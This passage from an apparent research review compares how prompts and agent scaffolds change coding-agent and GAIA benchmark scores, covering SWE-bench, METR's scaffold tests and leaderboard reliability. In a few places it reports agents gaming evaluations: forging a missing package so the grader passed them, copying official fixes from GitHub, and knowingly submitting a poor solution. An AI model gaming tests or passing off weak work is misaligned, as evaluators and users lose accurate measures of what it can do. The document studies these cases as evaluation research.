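Instructions about output format have mixed effects. In the first Wharton report, removing the sentence that specified the answer's format lowered the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 trials by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o-mini. But the share answered correctly in most trials changed by only 1.5 points for each model, in opposite directions. These results show an effect mainly on consistency, although Meincke and colleagues conclude that formatting is consistently important. The sentence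 asked for a reply beginning "The correct answer is", so it may have made the models answer at once and left less room for variation. An instruction like this can be essential when software has to read the reply, but it can also lower accuracy on problems that need written reasoning.

Developers' advice partly agrees with this evidence. According to Nori and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 guide to its reasoning models advised against step-by-step prompts and warned that examples or too much retrieved text could lower performance. The later Wharton tests support the first point, since step-by-step prompts raised average accuracy by at most about 3 points and slowed replies. The warning about examples fits the medical tests but is too broad for tasks like rating offensiveness, where examples define the standard.

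Penn Today says that guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic encourages users to give the model a role, such as maths teacher or tax expert, but the Wharton results give no reason to expect more accurate answers from this. A role could still be a quick way to ask for a certain tone or level of explanation, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. The Wharton researchers suggest that organisations will gain more from how they frame tasks, what material they supply and how they check the results. This is sensible, but their persona study didn't test those alternatives.

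## What scaffolds added for coding agents, 2024 to 2025

A model can answer an exam question from the prompt alone, but to repair a large program it has to find the faulty code among thousands of files, change it and check that the change works. In 2024 and 2025, researchers built dozens of scaffolds for this job and tested many of them on the SWE-bench benchmark. Some of these tests kept the model fixed, so they roughly show how much of the improvement came from having tools, how much from a better interface to them, and how much from added reasoning routines such as planning or critique.

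### How SWE-bench grades a repair

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from GitHub, where programmers share code. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues, and developers respond with changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 sets of changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass.

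The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the developer's fix, and has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that came with the developer's fix, which the model hasn't seen. It also runs other tests, a median of 51 per issue, to check that existing features still work. The issue counts as resolved only if every test passes. On average, an issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the developer's fix changes 33 of them.

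Jimenez and colleagues first tested models without tools. A search program put the files that shared the most words with each issue into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch in one reply. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues and GPT-4 Turbo 1.31%.

One obstacle was finding the right code. In almost half the tasks, a prompt with room for 27,000 tokens of code contained none of the files that needed changing. Making room for more code didn't help, because Claude 2's score fell as the prompt grew. Even when the prompt contained exactly the files that the developer had changed, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8% of tasks. Another obstacle was writing a valid patch. Only 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches could be applied to the code, and a model that can't run anything can't check whether its patch applies.

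### One issue, from search to submission

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) put the model in a ReAct loop and gave it commands designed for language models. In one example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, a function that sorts equations by type checked whether all the coefficients were 1, but not whether all the powers were the same. The edit in step 4 is the model's own, and the other steps follow a common order of commands in successful repairs.

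1. Reproduce: the model writes a short script that should trigger the bug, runs it and reads the output.
2. Search: it looks for a file name or a term from the issue. The software lists the matches, but if there are more than 50 it asks for a narrower search.
3. Open: the relevant file has 3,093 lines. The viewer shows at most 100 at a time, with line numbers.
4. Edit: the model replaces lines 404 to 407 with a version that also requires equal powers. The software checks the syntax and shows the result. If the edit contains a serious syntax error, the software rejects it and shows the error with the old and proposed code.
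5. Test: the model runs its script again and returns to editing if the bug is still there.
6. Submit: it deletes the script, and the software turns the remaining changes into a patch.

To keep the prompt short, the software also reduces all but the last five command results to one line each.

### Tools, and a better interface to them

Yang and colleagues compared this scaffold with a plain Linux command line, where the model could also read, edit and run files, but only with the standard commands. They used SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 bug fixes that are more self-contained.

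| Set-up with GPT-4 Turbo | Issues resolved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Files supplied by a search program, one reply | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Plain command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | $1.67 |

Access to tools and their feedback added 8.3 points, and the better interface added another 7.0. In log-odds, the gains are 1.5 and 0.6, so access mattered much more on that scale. Yang and colleagues give a larger figure for the interface, 10.7 points, but in their comparison SWE-agent's prompt included a worked demonstration and the command line's did not. When neither has the demonstration, the gap is 9.0 points.

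The gain from access combines the effects of searching for code and running it, and no test separated the two. Results for Claude 3 Opus on the full benchmark suggest that finding the right code probably accounts for much of what tools added. The model resolved 3.8% of issues when given files from the search program, and 9.4% when Jimenez and colleagues showed it only the code around the correct lines. With SWE-agent, it had to find the lines itself and resolved 10.5%.

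Yang and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the interface one at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Issues resolved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
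| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No worked demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |

A badly designed tool was worse than no tool. When search results appeared one at a time, as in many text editors for people, the model tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or context window. Showing the model whole files or its full history also lowered the score, probably because this filled the prompt with irrelevant text.

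The syntax check rejected at least one of the model's edits in just over half of the full benchmark's tasks, and after one rejection the model's chance of eventually making a successful edit was only 57%. But when GPT-4o sorted the failures on Lite by cause, it attributed only 23% to repeated failed edits and 52% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow, which a better editor can do little to prevent.

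The losses in the table don't add up to the interface's total effect. Removing just the edit command lowered the score by 7.7 points, while replacing the whole interface with a command line lowered it by 7.0. The parts were designed to work together, so removing one can also make the others less useful.

The smaller differences may be noise. Six runs of the unchanged scaffold scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so drops of 5 points or more are hard to explain by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found more variation in 60,000 later attempts with three models and two scaffolds. Their single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by their analysis, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs.

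### A fixed pipeline in place of the loop

SWE-agent's model chooses every command. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether it needs that freedom, and built a pipeline in which the software fixes the order of the steps:

1. Locate: the model sees a tree of file names and picks suspicious files, with help from a search by meaning. It then sees only the headings of the classes and functions in the top three files, picks the relevant ones, reads their code and chooses where to edit. It makes this last choice four times.
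2. Repair: for each of the four sets of locations, the model writes ten patches.
3. Select: the software runs the project's existing tests and a new test, written by the model, that tries to reproduce the bug. It discards the patches that do worse and takes the most common of the rest.

Xia and colleagues compared the result with published scores on SWE-bench Lite. These scaffolds all used GPT-4o:

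| Scaffold | Issues resolved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 18.3% | $2.53 |
| AppMap Navie | 21.7% | not published |
| Moatless | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | 30.7% | not published |
| Agentless | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| MentatBot (closed source) | 38.0% | not published |

With the same model, the best scaffold scored about twice as high as the worst. Agentless beat SWE-agent by nearly 14 points at under a third of the cost, so GPT-4o could do well without choosing its own next step in a loop. Agentless also chose among 40 patches, while SWE-agent submitted the outcome of one attempt, so the result doesn't show that the loop itself was harmful.

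Xia and colleagues measured how much patch selection contributed. A plain vote among the 40 patches resolved 77 of the 300 issues. Running the project's existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the model's own tests raised it to 96. At least one of the 40 patches was correct for 126 issues, so better selection could have resolved up to 30 more.

The model's tests were often wrong. It wrote a test that reproduced the bug for 213 issues, but the developers' real fixes passed only 94 of those tests. Faulty tests had hurt Reflexion because it tried to repair correct programs that failed them. They do less harm in Agentless because it never rewrites a failing patch, and it ignores the new test if every patch fails it.

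The leading closed-source agents still did better than Agentless on issues that gave no clue to the bug's location. They could choose each step based on what they had found in the code, while Agentless's fixed pipeline had to choose its files near the start.

### Added planning and critique

Evidence for extra reasoning routines is much weaker. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three with GPT-5-mini on issues from two projects, Django and SymPy. The routines were ordinary chain of thought, step-back prompting, in which the model considers the general principle before the details, and Self-Refine, a loop of feedback and revision.

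| Routine | Django | SymPy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 58.3% | 61.8% |
| Step-back | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| Self-Refine | 56.9% | 58.2% |

Step-back prompting solved one more Django issue than chain of thought, while Self-Refine solved three fewer Django issues and two fewer SymPy issues than chain of thought. Differences this small could easily be chance. The test also can't show whether reasoning itself helps a coding agent, because all three set-ups included some.

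Agentless offers a little evidence on planning. When the model went straight from files to lines without first choosing functions, the share of issues for which it kept the right location fell from 50.7% to 47.0%. It also had to read more code, so some of the benefit of choosing functions first probably came from a shorter prompt.

Hao and colleagues' own system has one model read the records of an agent's attempts and rewrite its scaffold. They noticed that agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submitted patch empty. Adding a check before submission alone raised the pass rate by more than 2%. This improvement to the interface helped more than either of the added routines. The system's complete rewrite of the scaffold solved only five more issues than chain of thought across the two projects, although it gained more on data-science tasks.

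### Back to a command line

In 2025, the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, which drops the special commands for searching, viewing and editing. The model works in the same loop but writes only ordinary shell commands. The design is close to the command-line baseline that scored 11.0% with GPT-4 Turbo.

If a newer model does well in a plain scaffold, it can evidently manage without an interface built for it. The 2024 results can still be right, because GPT-4 Turbo made editing and searching mistakes that a newer model may avoid. Measuring what the interface still adds requires testing the same model with and without it. A plain scaffold is also useful for comparing models, because it contains little that a developer could have tuned to one of them.

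### Five scaffolds with the same model

Hao and colleagues also compared five leading open-source scaffolds on SWE-bench Lite, all using GPT-4o. The best solved 147 of the 300 issues, and the others each solved between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o could solve 37 of the issues the best scaffold missed if the scaffold were better designed.

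That figure is too high, because running one scaffold again also solves new issues. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times. The best run solved 56 issues, but any five runs together solved 94 on average. The same subtraction would suggest that a better design could solve 38 more issues, even though all six runs used the same design.

SWE-agent's runs used GPT-4 Turbo and scored much lower, so they can't show how many of the 37 issues came from luck. Some probably came from real differences between the scaffolds, which search and test in different ways. To find out, a researcher would have to run each scaffold five times and check whether five different scaffolds together solve more issues than five runs of the best one.

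Chance also makes the overlap look too small. If a scaffold solves an issue in 80% of its runs, five independent runs will all succeed only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). So an issue missing from the 52 may still be one that every scaffold usually solves.

Even the real part of the gain would be hard to achieve in practice, because a developer who ran all five scaffolds would have to pick the right one of five patches for each issue without seeing the hidden tests. Agentless had the same problem with its 40 patches per issue, and failed to pick a correct one for 30 of the 126 issues it could have solved.

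### Faults in the benchmark

Xia and colleagues read all the issues in SWE-bench Lite and found that 4.3% contained the exact patch. Another 10% left out necessary information, such as the wording of an error message that the hidden tests required, and 5% suggested a misleading solution. Removing these issues left 249 and raised Agentless's score from 32.0% to 33.7%, but hardly changed the ranking of the scaffolds.

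OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on a cleaner set of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists the problems the new set was meant to fix: overly specific tests, vague descriptions and software that was hard to set up. Evaluators have since judged this set flawed and saturated too. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's tasks. A high score on SWE-bench Verified may therefore partly reflect memorization, and many of the remaining failures may be due to faulty tests.

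## The same model in different scaffolds, 2026

GPT-4o resolved about twice as many SWE-bench Lite issues in the best scaffold of 2024 as in the worst. Similar comparisons with newer models in 2026 had mixed results. Some showed no clear difference in success between scaffolds, while in others the same model scored 28, 34 or nearly 48 points higher in one scaffold than in another. Most of the large gaps occurred when one scaffold suited the task badly or had different tools. Well-built coding scaffolds usually score within a few points of each other, although one may use many times as many tokens as another.

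### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own scaffolds

Claude Code and Codex are the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. METR measures most of its time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds instead, and some readers suspected that this made the models look weaker than they are. In February 2026, METR tested this by running one model from each company in both kinds of scaffold.

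| Scaffold | How it chooses the next action |
|---|---|
| ReAct (METR) | The model acts, reads the result and repeats |
| Triframe (METR) | One call to the model advises on strategy, several propose actions, several more rate the proposals, and the software carries out the top-rated one |
| Codex | A simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated file editor |
| Claude Code | A simple loop that can also start extra agents to search code or plan |

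The prompts in Codex and Claude Code are also much more elaborate, and tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR compared the time horizons with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a new set of tasks at random from those tested, with repeats allowed, and recalculating both horizons. If two scaffolds are equally good, each comes out ahead in about half of the draws. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, METR's scaffold, in 14.5%, so Triframe was ahead in about 85%. Statistical significance would usually require 97.5%.

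These percentages measure how sure METR can be about which scaffold is better, not how much better it is. The GPT-5 result in particular is consistent with a moderate advantage for Triframe. METR concluded only that the choice of scaffold makes no huge difference for these two models.

METR also checked whether the test might have been unfair to the commercial scaffolds. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at its budget of 8 million tokens, so METR raised the budget to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. The scoring software had also rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

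The transcripts suggest that the commercial scaffolds did no better partly because people normally use them interactively and can step in, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

The baseline was also demanding, because METR compared each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to work better for that model in preliminary runs, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The test's main weakness is that it covers only two models. METR also ran GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may use Codex much better, though METR doubts that switching models would more than double the time horizon. An earlier METR trial of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex found no major improvement either.

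### Similar success for up to 40 times the tokens

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) compared three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, ran on 50 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

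Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same for both models. Agents in Goose mostly failed through faulty reasoning. In OpenHands-SDK they tended to fail at checking their work or run out of turns, and in OpenCode they tended to loop idly until time ran out. A developer would therefore have to fix different things in each scaffold, even if their success rates were the same.

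With only 50 tasks, the test could easily miss a real difference in success. If two scaffolds get different results on one task in five, the 95% interval around the difference in success rate extends about 12 percentage points in each direction. A 40-fold difference in tokens is much harder to attribute to chance, although it is the most extreme ratio in the study.

### Three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks

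Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of the same kind in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of coding tasks intended as a successor to SWE-bench Verified. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of its 731 public tasks, mostly because the grading was faulty or the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. This left 642 tasks, 51 of which they marked as hard.

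They then ran three open-weight models, each at its highest reasoning setting, in three scaffolds. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and do not have this time limit. The table shows the share of all 642 tasks solved, with the number of hard tasks solved in brackets.

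| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) | 7.5 |

GLM-5.3's differences between scaffolds are well within the range of chance. It solved 15 tasks only in mini-swe-agent and 21 only in Pi, and two runs in the same scaffold might differ as much. Kimi K3's gap between Pi and OpenCode is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but Dan and colleagues made nine such comparisons, and one result this strong among nine could easily be luck.

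A fault may also have contributed to Kimi K3's gap. Pi and OpenCode made agents use a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, than the grader used. This crashed the grader in five of Kimi K3's trials in Pi and two in OpenCode. The three extra crashes in Pi could account for three of the 11 tasks in the gap.

Inkling's lower score in Pi is not due to chance, since it solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi. The difference is especially large on the hard tasks, where its success rate was 41% in Pi and 63% in OpenCode. Both scaffolds have structured file tools, so having such tools doesn't explain the difference.

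Token use again depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold. Choosing Pi over mini-swe-agent would therefore halve Kimi K3's token use per solved task but lower its accuracy by perhaps a point or two.

Dan and colleagues also broke down the variation in success across attempts by source. Differences between tasks accounted for 32%, between models for 2.7% and between scaffolds for 0.3%. The pairing of model and scaffold accounted for another 0.4%, and the remaining 65% was unexplained. The model accounted for about four times as much variation as the scaffold and the pairing together. That ratio would change with other models or scaffolds, because it depends on how much the tested ones differ.

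The study has other limits. It tested no leading closed model, and each model attempted each task only once in each scaffold, apart from reruns after certain failures. The grader also ran in the container that the agent had just used. In their main tests, Dan and colleagues found that this sometimes let agents pass by forging a missing software package, so a few of the successes here may be undeserved.

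### Gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions that require general assistants to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, by the independent researcher Jason Starace, tested five models in three scaffolds on the two easier levels of GAIA. Starace published the hypotheses and design before collecting the data and gave each model three attempts at every question.

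One scaffold was an ordinary ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that either accepted the answer or sent it back with a reason. The last had the model write a complete plan without tools, then gave the plan to a fresh copy of the model to carry out. These are the results on the 86 level 2 questions, with every attempt counted:

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap in points | Largest gap without faulty attempts |
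|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

The last column differs because of a software fault that affected only the Claude models. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library didn't recognise, which ended the attempt. At level 2, the fault ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with the planner, actor and rater, 53 with the separate plan, and none in ReAct, which reached the web through a different tool.

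Opus's gap is 14 points if these attempts count as failures and 28 if they are left out. Counting them as failures attributes a fault in Anthropic's software to the scaffold, but leaving them out is fair only if they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which seems unlikely. The fault occurred after the software had trimmed earlier web results from the model's context, so it probably affected longer and harder attempts. If half of the 43 would have succeeded, the gap would be 22 points.

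A bigger problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model operated page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools, and says that any comparison with ReAct measures the tools as well as the loop. On average, agents made 22 tool calls per level 2 attempt in ReAct, 8.8 with the planner, actor and rater, and 6.4 with the separate plan. Part of that difference may be because finding a page in a browser takes more steps than running a search.

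The two scaffolds with identical tools give a cleaner comparison. Excluding the faulty attempts, Opus scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 82% with the separate plan. Nearly all of its 28-point gap is therefore between ReAct and these two scaffolds, and the difference in tools could explain much of it.

Other models' scores still differed widely between scaffolds with identical tools. Haiku scored 20 points higher with the planner, actor and rater than with the separate plan, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with the separate plan. So a scaffold's structure alone can make a large difference, and the better structure depends on the model. The size of the gap had no simple relation to the strength of the model.

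The published design also called for reasoning mode to be on, but Starace ran every model with it off because pilot runs showed that the costs would be unpredictable. A scaffold that requires a written plan makes the model do some of the reasoning it would otherwise do in reasoning mode before acting. So the gaps might well be smaller with reasoning on, which is how most people would run these models on hard questions.

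### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. For most benchmarks, they used a scaffold other researchers had built for that benchmark. On some, they also ran their own generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

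The specialist scaffold scored higher than the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, whose tasks are to reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 coding tasks. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Some of the gaps between scaffolds are very large. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite the leaderboard's results for SWE-bench Verified Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist scaffold, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. For o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 percentage points.

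Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue from such cases that, among leading models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They point out that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro when all used the same scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code (55.4%) than in that scaffold (45.9%). But they compared only top models, whose scores were bound to be close. Including weaker models would have made the spread much wider.

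The 9.5-point gap also comes from the original version of SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those once they blocked the site. Claude Code has web tools, which they switched off for their own tests. If Opus 4.5 could use such tools in the older test, some of its gain may have come from looking up answers.

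Gundlach and colleagues used the leaderboard's data to compare the influence of scaffolds and models across all the benchmarks. They started from a regression of the form

log-odds of success = benchmark effect + b × log(price),

where the price is what the run cost. This accounted for 52% of the variation in scores, after an adjustment for the number of terms. They then added a separate term for each model, or instead a term for each scaffold, and saw how much the fit improved. It improved more with the scaffolds.

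The result concerns performance for a given price, as Gundlach and colleagues say in their summary. That may be what someone with a fixed budget needs to know, but it does not mean that scaffolds explain more of the differences in accuracy than models do. Stronger models usually cost more per token, so the price term absorbs part of their advantage before the model terms enter.

The result also depends heavily on one generalist baseline. Researchers ran most of the specialist scaffolds on a single benchmark, so the data mainly compare each specialist with that same generalist, and a stronger one would have made the specialists look worse. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge the dependence and note that the specialists would have looked even better against a baseline without tools.

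Their most striking figure is that a specialist scaffold can reach the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. This compares the cheapest way of reaching a given accuracy in each scaffold, which may use a different model in each, so it isn't a 100-fold saving for one model. The leaderboard's own example, a ninefold cost difference on the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, is between GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold and Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold, so both the model and the scaffold differ there too.

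### Why the results differ so much

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring gaps in percentage points. The models in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 test scored between 84% and 98%, which left little room for a better scaffold to add points. Most scores in the leaderboard comparisons were nearer the middle of the scale. The table converts several gaps to log-odds.

| Comparison | Lower and higher score | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
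|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6%, 96.6% | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Kimi K3, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0%, 97.7% | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| Opus 4.7, GAIA, all attempts | 55.8%, 69.8% | 14 | 0.60 |
| Inkling, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1%, 91.6% | 7.5 | 0.72 |
| Opus 4.7, GAIA, without faulty attempts | 55.8%, 83.7% | 28 | 1.40 |
| Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34%, 68% | 34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12%, 46% | 34 | 1.83 |

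Kimi K3's gap of 1.7 points is almost as large in log-odds as Opus's gap of 14 points. The same shift in log-odds would raise a score of 50% to 64%. Kimi K3's estimate is much less certain because it rests on few failures, but a small gap near the top of the scale is still weak evidence that scaffolds hardly matter. The leaderboard's gaps remain two or three times as large in log-odds, so the ceiling explains only part of the disagreement.

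The smaller studies can miss real differences by chance, but chance alone can't explain the largest gaps. Sonnet 4.5's drop from 68% to 34% on 50 tasks is a difference of 17 tasks, about 3.6 times the standard error even if the two runs were independent. The figure of nearly 48 points for o4-mini is probably partly due to luck, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose it as an extreme case.

One weak scaffold best explains the leaderboard's gaps. GPT-5 solved only 12% of the coding tasks in the generalist scaffold and nearly four times as many in SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues built for such tasks. METR found no comparable gap between Codex and the scaffolds it already used and trusted. A simple scaffold can still perform well, though. With only a command line, mini-swe-agent came within about two points of the best scaffold for all three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

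Faults in a scaffold can have the same effect as poor design. Kapoor and colleagues examined logs from three benchmarks and found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. One benchmark's prompt required a blank answer when the model couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions differed, and models lost points by following the scaffold. The researchers also discarded a scaffold for a customer-service benchmark because its worked examples came from the test, which would have inflated its scores.

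Opus's gap on GAIA most likely comes from differences in tools, since ReAct had a web browser and the other two scaffolds had a search tool. The coding studies found smaller gaps partly because their scaffolds had more similar tools. All of them let the model read and edit files and run commands. A command line can replace most specialised tools, but a research assistant has no similar substitute for proper web search.

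Token budgets explain little of the disagreement in success rates. METR quadrupled Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code and saw almost no change. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, agents had no token limit, and the typical failed run wrote 1.6 to 2 times as much as the typical successful one, so the failures didn't come from stopping early. A budget could still decide the result of other tests, because when one scaffold uses 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, a cap could stop it before it finishes while hardly affecting the other.

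The same scaffold change can help one model and hurt another because different models suit different scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. On the GAIA leaderboard, moving from the generalist scaffold to a research scaffold called Open Deep Research raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Similarly, Inkling had trouble with Pi, but GLM-5.3 did as well there as in any other scaffold.

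Developers can create this kind of fit on purpose by training a model in the scaffold they plan to sell with it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why Claude models score exceptionally high in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, but they say their data can't confirm it. METR's result for Opus 4.5, on a different set of tasks, doesn't support this explanation either. If training in Claude Code does help, the benefit may be limited to certain kinds of work, or it may carry over to other scaffolds.

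### When a change of scaffold reorders the models

A scaffold that raises every model's log-odds of success by the same amount changes the scores on a leaderboard but not the ranking. The ranking changes only when a lower-ranked model gains enough more than a higher-ranked one to overtake it.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how often this is likely to happen. They analysed 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds. For each benchmark they estimated how much models differ in general, how much they differ on particular tasks, and how much each model's result depends on its scaffold. From these they calculated what they call inter-scaffold reliability:

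ρ = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + E/n).

Here M is the variance between models, T the variance from models being better at some tasks than others, S the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, E the unexplained variance, and n the number of tasks. As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by n approach zero, leaving M / (M + S). The formula omits any effect a scaffold has on all models equally, because that effect can't change their order.

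If M is 1 and S is 0.25, the reliability is 0.8, and most of the ranking would stay the same after a change of scaffold. On a leaderboard of only the top few models, M might fall to 0.1 while S stays the same, which lowers the reliability to 0.29. The order of the top models, including which comes first, is therefore less stable than the ranking as a whole.

Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance that two randomly chosen models swap places in a new scaffold is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the reliability. That chance is 45% on Online Mind2Web, close to the 50% expected if the order were random, and 18% on CORE-Bench Hard.

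Both results fit the earlier findings. On Online Mind2Web, different companies' models did better in different scaffolds, which makes S large. On CORE-Bench Hard, the specialist scaffold raised most models' scores, so the choice of scaffold greatly affected scores but had much less effect on rankings.

The estimates are rough because most of these benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two benchmarks is probably real.

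The same reasoning applies to the smaller studies. Inkling's score on SWE-Bench Pro V2 varied more across scaffolds than any other model's, yet it came last in all three because the other two models scored much higher. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 swapped places in Pi, where they were only 0.6 points apart.

On GAIA, Opus came third of five with ReAct. With the planner, actor and rater, it came third again if the faulty attempts count as failures and first if they don't.

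*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports results from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that comes with four scaffolds. Switching between them moved one model's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the models' ranking.

Their other example is their own benchmark, in which an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable database. The original scaffold handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the result, leaving the model almost nothing to decide. Two leading models scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues let the model make those decisions and checked its records against the correct ones, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Both changes were needed, because the original grading gave invented records the same mark as correct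 ones.

Adding tasks, a common response to an uncertain ranking, does not fix a poor match between model and scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited further tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by less than 0.1 on each of the nine benchmarks, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online Mind2Web. Rankings of complete systems, each a specific model in a specific scaffold, are already reliable, with values between 0.935 and 0.994 across the nine benchmarks. A company choosing an agent can use those rankings if it deploys the same scaffold.

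Ranking the models themselves requires testing them in more scaffolds. Averaging each model's results over k scaffolds divides S by k. If a ranking from one scaffold has a reliability of 0.15 with unlimited tasks, averaging over five scaffolds would raise it to about 0.47, and over ten to about 0.64. The extra scaffolds take several times as many runs, unless the tester uses fewer tasks in each.

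## Whether stronger models need less scaffolding, and how evaluators allow for it

Evaluators would have less need to test every model in many scaffolds if the gaps between scaffolds closed on their own, which could happen. Developers trained models to reason without being told to think step by step, and they may also train them to do the planning, checking and error recovery that scaffolds now supply. Gaps have narrowed on SWE-bench Verified but not on some other agent benchmarks, so evaluators still have to consider how much better a model might do in a scaffold they haven't tried.

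### Two predictions

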